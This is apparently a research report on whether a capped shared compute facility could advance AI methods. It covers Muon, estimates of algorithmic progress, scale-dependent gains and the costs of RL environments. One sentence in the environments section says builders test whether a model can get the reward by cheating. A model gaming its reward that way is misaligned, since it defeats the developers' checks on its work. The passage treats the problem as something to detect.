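Researchers mostly publish experiments that worked. Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, so the real totals were higher, and the gap can be very large. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes one search in full. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as efficiently as possible. In mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues) reported that AI agents struggled to reproduce the contest's past records even with detailed hints. A year later, Prime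 Intellect ran two agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps. In about two weeks, the agents did about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

The search took about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of top speed. It found an improvement of 2%. The average run used only 2 × 10^18 FLOP, so anyone who saw just the winning recipe would underestimate the compute used to find it by a factor of thousands. This is probably an extreme case, because the chips would otherwise have been idle and one agent sometimes spent hours on the same few settings.

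Leaving out failed runs is a serious problem when estimating the effect of a cap on total compute. If every total were really ten times higher, 14 of the 36 innovations would fit under 10^21 FLOP instead of 18. The omission makes no difference for a limit on the size of each run, because a failed run doesn't count against the next one. Prime Intellect's agents, for example, used twice the facility's limit in total, but no single run came close to it.

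Barnett also mostly leaves out later tests on larger models, which need large single runs. His total for Hoffmann and colleagues is smaller than the training compute of Chinchilla alone, so it can't include the run that confirmed their result. For fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, he lists DeepSeek's later validation as a separate entry, at 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP compared with 6.6 × 10^22 for the original work. Leaving out the larger tests makes a run-size limit look weaker than it is, unless someone outside the facility does them.

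Other gaps matter less for the facility. Counting the earlier research behind each innovation would raise the totals, but the facility's users can read old papers without redoing that research. Barnett also leaves out post-training and methods from closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies have some of the largest computers, so their innovations may well have taken more compute, though outsiders can't check.

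The main bias in the other direction is that past researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, researchers would test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs earlier and choose problems that take less compute to study. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. He adds that a strict cap might push research towards methods that suit small models. That would make the results less useful to frontier developers but models below the limit more capable.

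### Muon: from a speed contest to Kimi K2

Muon, which came out of the same speed contest, is too recent to be in Barnett's data, but its path from tiny runs to a very large one is unusually well documented. It is an optimiser, the part of a training program that decides how to change the parameters after each step. The standard choice has been AdamW, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon handles a whole matrix of parameters at once:

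1. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and add it to a fading sum of earlier gradients. Call the result M.
2. Split M into independent directions of change, M = U Σ V^T, where Σ contains the strength of each direction. Usually a few are much stronger than the rest.
3. Drop Σ and use U V^T, which gives every direction the same strength. Multiply it by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters, which moves them towards a lower loss.

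Splitting M exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales M down, calls it X, and replaces X five times with

aX + b(XX^T)X + c(XX^T)²X

where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The result is close to U V^T, and the calculation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly.

Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, and his collaborators worked out many of these details in an even smaller contest to train a network to recognise tiny images. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimiser cut the record there from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 chip. A run of that length takes less than 10^15 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the facility's limit. The idea for this kind of approximation came from a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse.

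A copy of the language-model contest's early records in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* shows that on 4 October 2024, Muon lowered the best time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes on eight H100s. Later that month, contestants applied their whole recipe to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and matched the largest GPT-2 model on one benchmark for $233 instead of $576. By late 2025 the record was down to 2 minutes 20 seconds. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the latest improvements appeared only in the contest's own code, so a survey of published papers would miss them.

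At least one frontier company is interested in research on this scale. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest the company ran, in which each entrant had ten minutes of training on eight H100s and the finished model and code had to fit into 16 megabytes. Over 1,000 people took part, and the cloud company Runpod sponsored $1 million of compute. OpenAI ran the contest partly to find talented researchers. It is unknown whether any of the entries has improved OpenAI's own models.

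Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, adopted Muon within months. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more data. Some parameters grew so large that the 16-bit numbers used in training could no longer represent them precisely. The team fixed this by adding weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

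The size of Muon's changes also depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the squares of all the entries in U V^T add up to the smaller of A and B. There are A × B entries, so the average square is 1/max(A, B) and a typical entry has size 1/√max(A, B). Large matrices therefore changed too slowly. Liu and colleagues multiplied each change by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the size of a typical entry about 0.2 in every matrix, similar to AdamW. They tested both corrections on models with about 800 million parameters.

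Next they trained five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law for each optimiser. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. To check this on a larger model, they trained Moonlight, which has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.2 billion of them on each token. After 1.2 trillion tokens it scored 37.2 on a programming test, while an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW scored 29.3. The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU, and the AdamW model scored higher on one reasoning test.

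Moonshot next trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active on each token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that plain Muon again caused a problem in a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. The largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that often makes the loss jump and can ruin a run. These scores determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one, and each is the product of two vectors, a query and a key. One existing remedy acted too late in the calculation, and another didn't work with K2's type of attention.

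The team's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every training step. If S is above 100, it multiplies both the parameters that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by √(100/S), which brings the score back to 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. The largest score stayed at 100 early on and settled below it after about 30% of training.

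| Run | Approximate FLOP | Compared with a limit of 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest record with Muon, October 2024 | 5 × 10^18 | 1/2,000 |
| Largest run in Moonshot's scaling-law series | 3.5 × 10^20 | 1/30 |
| Longest test of weight decay | 5 × 10^20 | 1/20 |
| Moonlight, February 2025 | 8 × 10^22 | 8 times |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | 300 times |

The invention of Muon, Moonshot's two corrections and the scaling laws would all have fitted within the facility's limit of 10^22 FLOP per run. Moonlight would not, and even the comparison at 1.2 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP for each model. It is less clear whether the facility could have found the unstable attention scores. They appeared in a bigger model, but the limit restricts FLOP and not the number of parameters. A model with 9 billion active parameters can train on 185 billion tokens before it reaches 10^22 FLOP,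 and K2 itself could have trained on about 50 billion. If the scores passed 1,000 within that time, researchers at the facility could have found the problem and tested a solution, but they could not have shown that the solution would keep working for 15.5 trillion tokens.

If Muon's 1.9-fold gain held for K2, Moonshot would have needed about 2.8 × 10^24 more FLOP to get the same result with AdamW. The gain may have been much smaller, since *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that the advantage of new optimisers over a well-tuned AdamW falls to a factor of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that rate, the saving would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times what Moonshot used for its two series of scaling-law runs, excluding the search for AdamW's best settings. Other developers could use Muon without repeating the research. NVIDIA lists GLM-5 among the models trained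 with it, and *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also uses it, with Moonshot's factor of 0.2 changed to 0.18.

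## Do gains found in small runs hold in large ones?

Muon roughly halved the compute that Moonshot needed in its small runs, but its advantage at the scale of Kimi K2 is unknown. Scale-dependent gains, which change with the size of the training run, seem to explain much of the recorded progress in AI methods. They also affect how long a fixed limit on run size would remain meaningful.

### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

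The figure of 3 times a year that Scher and colleagues use comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the standard scaling formula and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(nt) and D_eff = D × e^(dt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates at which better methods make parameters and data go further. The fit finds the rates that best explain why newer models have a lower loss than older ones of the same size. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. It doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed for a given loss therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded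 to 3. Extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. For image recognition, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar estimate, that the compute needed for a given score halves every nine months.

Later estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They used families of Llama models, whose members share data and methods, to measure how much capability rises with compute alone, and counted the rest of the improvement as algorithmic progress. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on the family used, with Llama 2 giving fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold.

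The highest well-known figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of capability levels on a benchmark index, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by his judgement fell by a factor of about 60 (1.76 orders of magnitude). For the following year, he expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

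These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scher's data include post-training and reasoning models. One objection in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is that a reasoning model may need less compute in training because it uses more when it answers. Later developers can also train on the outputs of stronger models, and estimates usually leave out the compute that went into those models. Developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

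The data are also thin. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, a full year would bring an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million times. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need assumptions, for example that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the growth rate in the 2024 study as much as nine times slower. The assumption is certainly false, because *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' private techniques change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, which is nearly four years of progress at 3 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

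All these studies compare models that developers had released. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained new models from the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, with at most 10^19 FLOP per run. At that size, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by 3.7. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han suggest that their runs were too small to show many of the gains.

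This is the most relevant rate for a facility that admits only small runs, although 10^19 FLOP is a thousandth of the hypothetical limit. An independent, much rougher estimate is close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73. By its guess, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. Methods and data together would then account for a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 a year.

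### Rebuilding the progress from its parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time to see how much it contributes. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

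Most of the gains were small. Normalisation keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, and moving it from after each layer to before it gave a 1.87x gain. AdamW gave a 1.67x gain over SGD, an older, simpler optimiser. A newer method of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17x. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

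The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching to the Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute over the design that the modern model replaced, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, multiplication predicts a gain of 3.55 times, and the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component works worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for, so replacing it alone exaggerates its importance. Patel and Han's numbers show the same pattern. Multiplying their gains for data and recipes gives 44 times, but a gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only 15 times over six years. A developer who adopts ten methods from ten papers should therefore expect to save much less compute than the product of the published gains implies.

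Even the combined figures are rough. Gundlach and colleagues took them from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Using individual training runs instead gives 5.9 rather than 7.9, and 2.7 rather than 1.33.

### Two changes that grow with scale

The older design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. A Transformer can look directly at all earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss of each design at each amount of compute C:

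Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The rest of the loss falls faster with compute for the Transformer, so its advantage grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C FLOP. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so a tenfold increase in C multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. In the experiments, the ratio rose from 7.9 for a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP to 29 for one trained with a few times 10^16.

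An early Transformer without the four later changes had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089 compared with 0.093), so those changes seem to help about as much in the largest of these runs as in the smallest. The same was true of the choice between SGD and a more modern optimiser. Ordinary improvements carried over from smaller runs to larger ones in this study, but the gains were small.

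The other change whose benefit grows with scale is the switch from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who misjudged how much data large models need, to those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas without training any models. Their equation gives a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and more than 10 at 10^24. They assumed that developers would otherwise have followed the older laws exactly. Ho and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 2 to 4 for frontier models in 2024.

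For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues then put the pieces together at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of parameters and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because gains multiply, each part's share is calculated from logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

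The level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP follows the average trend for notable models and is far below the frontier. Meta used almost 3,000 times as much compute for its largest Llama 3 model. The 1.3 × 10^22 level is also almost exactly the facility's run-size limit. If the extrapolation is right, users of the facility could train at a scale where both changes already make a large difference.

### Can models under 30 million parameters settle this?

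The fitted curves rely on LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 estimate extrapolates them by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. A small error in the exponents can therefore change the estimate a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves correct at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their large share is a more robust result than the total of 3,360.

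Another weakness is that the LSTMs may have been poorly tuned. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, which might improve faster with compute under better settings. The models also processed only 128 tokens at a time, and the experiments didn't cover new data, post-training or any innovation after 2023. Epoch AI finds the argument for scale dependence plausible but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one study, and adds that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

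At least one important gain, from mixture-of-experts models, may depend more on scale than the study assumes. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume the gain is a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies with higher estimates. One puts the factor at 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other puts it at 20 for a run of 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

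Other gains shrink as runs get larger. Forethought cites work in which filtering out poor text helps small models, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han think their own gains probably shrink with scale too, because small models have less capacity and so benefit more from careful data selection. Their factor of 12 for data may therefore be too high for frontier models.

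Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress hard to define, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute and discover nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but is always 2 times that of an ordinary Transformer. Part of the trend that Ho and colleagues measured could therefore come from larger runs making better use of a few old ideas.

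### Multi-query attention and the dispute over large experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large models. They tested several methods on small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the unmodified model.

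| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The gains of the supposedly independent methods fell noticeably when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain nearly halved, though Sanderson and colleagues regard the results as support for their classification. The larger model's figures are also contradictory. Multi-query and sparse attention both finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which under the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1, but their reported gains are below 1. In any case, two model sizes this close together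 can't establish a trend.

Multi-query attention was developed when models were small and became more useful as they grew. In standard attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values for each token, and while the model writes, it has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Multi-query attention lets all heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 32 heads stores only 1/32 as much. In the original 2019 tests, training took almost the same time as before, but the decoder, the part of the network that writes the output, took 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46. The output was very slightly worse. Few people cared about the memory at the time because models were small. Memory became a serious constraint once developers ran large models on long texts, and Google's PaLM and several other large models adopted the method.

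A test of training efficiency doesn't measure the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is that it saves memory. Researchers could predict that saving without a large run, because it follows from the number of heads. Only the effect on quality needs testing in larger models.

Josephson (2025) wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the research, that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The main objection is that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in tiny experiments, with final runs of around 10^19 FLOP. The revised paper incorporates part of this objection. It now defines compute dependence by the scale at which an advance brings its largest benefits, and says that researchers may well discover the advance in small experiments.

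The reply doesn't show that small experiments are enough for every advance. These three are famous because they proved so useful, and large improvements are probably easier to notice in small runs than the many minor ones developers also depend on. Today's models also use later refinements of the three, some of which may have taken much more compute to find.

### Found, validated and useful at different scales

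Much of the disagreement disappears if one considers separately the scale at which researchers find an idea, the scale at which they confirm that it works, and the scale at which it saves the most compute.

| Advance | Where researchers found it | Where they validated it | Where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all | Translation tests, in runs of up to 2 × 10^19 | More with every increase in run size |
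| More data per parameter | Runs of up to 3 × 10^21 | Chinchilla, 5.8 × 10^23 | Little at 10^20, a lot above 10^23 |
| Multi-query attention | Around 10^19 | Speed in small tests, quality in larger models | Running large models on long texts |
| Muon | From below 10^15 to 5 × 10^18 | Moonlight, 8 × 10^22 | Possibly less in larger models |

Researchers could have found all four methods under a limit of 10^22 FLOP. The limit would have blocked the main validation runs for two of them, and the largest savings come from runs that the facility would refuse. An outside developer would have to pay for the final tests of a method published by the facility's users, but could choose from ideas that have already survived the cheaper tests.

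How much a run-size limit slows research depends on how well small runs predict large ones. A gain measured at only one size is weak evidence that it will hold at larger sizes. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers may also drop an idea that would help large models because it looks useless in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think compute limits would make some important methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

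Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by comparing two methods at several sizes and checking whether the gap between them grows. For LSTMs and Transformers, the fitted curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, a billionth of the facility's limit, and the Transformer's growing lead was clear in runs of 10^16 FLOP. A user of the facility could compare methods from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. That would reveal most steady trends, but it would miss problems that first appear in much larger or longer runs. Kimi K2's unstable attention scores may have been one such problem.

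Josephson also thinks that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough for leading companies to identify promising compute-dependent methods. A research group with 1% of the facility would have 100 H100s, far more than most academic researchers have now. The facility would therefore let them run the kind of experiment that Josephson considers an advantage of rich companies.

A gain can also shrink a great deal and still be valuable. In the earlier example, a group uses 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP to find a method with a gain of 1.5. If the gain falls to 1.1 in a developer's run of 10^26 FLOP, the method saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times what the group used. If the gain instead grows with scale, the method saves more than the original estimate of 26 times what the group used. The method would save the developer less than the group used only if the gain fell below about 1.013.

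### How long would a fixed limit hold?

Better methods also weaken the limit itself. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and that a cap bans runs above 10^24. The model becomes trainable under the cap once its compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 500. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, that takes

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(r)

If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, this takes 5.7 years, and if it falls by a factor of 60, it takes 1.5 years. To reach 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft requires no approval, the compute required must fall by a factor of 50,000.

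| Fall in required compute per year | Source of the rate | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 13.8 | 24 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI, catch-up in 2023–2025 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

*The Closing Window* (2026) uses the same range of 3 to 60 times a year to argue that governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute. Eventually, clusters too small to monitor would be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics card could do it, controls on compute would probably stop working altogether.

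Neither 3 nor 60 is a safe rate to assume under a cap, because developers achieved both while their runs were growing quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year. If many gains depend on scale, that growth raises the measured rate. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, when compute grows as it actually did, with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't repeat.

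Another problem with the 60-fold rate is that it describes developers catching up with existing models, and some of them could train on those models' outputs (distillation). Under a cap, copying could remain fast if the model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP already exists and outsiders can use it, but if nobody has trained it, researchers would have to reach its level with better methods alone. Ho and colleagues warn against the same kind of extrapolation. They never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model as good as a much larger one.

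Progress could also be faster than the record at constant compute indicates. Barnett suggests that a cap might push research towards methods that suit small models, and AI systems could run many of the experiments. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the past improvement in training data is the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. At 10^19 FLOP, data contributed more than model design, and such a search fits easily within the facility's limit.

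Forethought concludes that if most progress is scale-dependent, a hard cap on run size would last longer than the 3-fold trend implies, and a ban on algorithm research would be less necessary. That conclusion holds as long as everyone obeys the cap, but it doesn't extend to the methods researchers find in the meantime. Forethought also notes that a scale-dependent method that gives a 3-fold gain today could give a 100-fold gain in a later, much larger run. The facility's users would see only the smaller gain, while a developer who trained a large model after the cap ended, or outside it, would get the larger one.

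## What do reinforcement-learning environments built below the limit contribute?

Most of the estimates of algorithmic progress above concern pre-training, but developers now get many of a model's most valuable skills from reinforcement learning afterwards. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributes OpenAI's gains over 18 months to reinforcement learning on a single base model. Besides chips, reinforcement learning requires tasks to train on and a method for using scores to improve the model's parameters, and users of the shared facility could produce both.

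### A coding task, step by step

Many coding environments start from a real repository, the folder in which programmers keep a project's code and the history of every change. Suppose a calendar program miscounted the days in leap years until a programmer fixed it. A task builder can turn that fix into an exercise:

1. The model receives a prompt, which consists of a description of the fault and an instruction to repair it.
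2. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer system with a copy of the repository as it was before the fix. It can read files, edit code and run commands, and it sees the output of each command.
3. When the model stops, a grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed before the fix and should now pass. Others already passed and should still pass, which catches repairs that break something else.
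4. The grader gives a reward, typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. After several attempts at the same task, the training program changes the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

Only the last step is training and counts towards the run-size limit.

### Mostly human work

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for an Epoch AI report published in January 2026. The interviewees said that building tasks depends more on knowing a field well and having a lot of experience with current models than on expertise in machine learning. They found it fairly easy to find experts but hard to manage them and check their work, partly because some contractors had a language model do the job. Environments in which a model operates ordinary software also take a lot of routine programming, such as copying existing websites,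 and SemiAnalysis notes that AI companies outsource much of it. The sandboxes can run on ordinary processors.

Builders need AI chips mainly to let a trained model attempt their tasks. This shows whether a task is too easy or impossible, and whether the model can get the reward by cheating. Suppose a builder runs Kimi K2, with its 32.6 billion active parameters, 64 times on each of 10,000 tasks, and each attempt comes to 50,000 tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one task takes

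64 × 50,000 × 2 × 32.6 × 10^9 ≈ 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP

and the whole collection takes 2.1 × 10^21. That is a fifth of the facility's limit for one training run, and none of it counts towards the limit. At MIRI's price for training compute it would cost about $2,000. The real bill would be higher, since generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does and builders repeat the tests after each correction. But even at a hundred times that price, the compute would cost $200,000, while Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, or $2 million to $20 million for 10,000.

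Labour is also a large part of the cost at Mercor, an American company that hires experts to write and grade training material. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that lawyers can earn that rate for this kind of work. Mercor also spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, though the salaries probably don't include the contractors' pay.

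### Prices and demand

Barber and Denain found that contracts between environment companies and AI developers often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive access costs four to five times as much. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that the compute for training on a task costs about $2,400, which can be more than the price of the task itself. A developer that buys cheap, faulty tasks can therefore waste more on compute than it saves.

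Total spending on environments is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year, but *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (Wing VC, 2026) put the company's actual spending at tens of millions a year. Newer figures cover all kinds of training data. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, with about 91% coming from model developers. In July it bought the environment start-up Deeptune (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, some of which supply environments, according to *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026).

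Compute costs far more than environments. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Environments are still scarce because good ones depend on skilled people whose work is hard to check. Free chips at a shared facility would do little to relieve that shortage, so the facility would probably help environment builders less than it would help people who study training methods.

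Some environments are already free. Prime Intellect runs a public Environments Hub, which two of its employees discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, and pays outsiders to build environments for it. Its list of paid projects includes the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest for researchers that is now also used as a training exercise for models.

### One environment, many models

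A sandbox and a grader work the same way for models of any size. Sellers can supply one environment to several developers, and each developer can reuse it for its next model. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, and when these become too easy, a builder can write harder ones without rebuilding the software. Developers can also use an environment to test models, or collect successful attempts as training examples for another model.

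The best evidence that environments can be reused across model sizes comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues trained two models on the same public collection of about 53,000 maths problems. One model had 8 billion parameters, and the other was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and many more in total. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and was on track for a much higher final score, so at least in this case, the same tasks were more useful for training the larger model.

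### GRPO: learning from a group of attempts

A widely used way to turn rewards into parameter changes is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how high a score to expect. GRPO saves that expense. It has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the expectation. If the rewards are r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

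A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1 … r_G) / (standard deviation of r_1 … r_G)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths question and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The training program raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of those in each wrong answer about a third as strongly. If three answers are correct, each has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

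GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, the program computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the new parameters and its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ within the two bounds. If ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising the probability of a good token by more than 20%. A further penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

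Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving a large influence to questions that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. For example, one correct answer among 64 gets an advantage of 7.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division, though this gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions. Khatri and colleagues compared such variants and found little difference.

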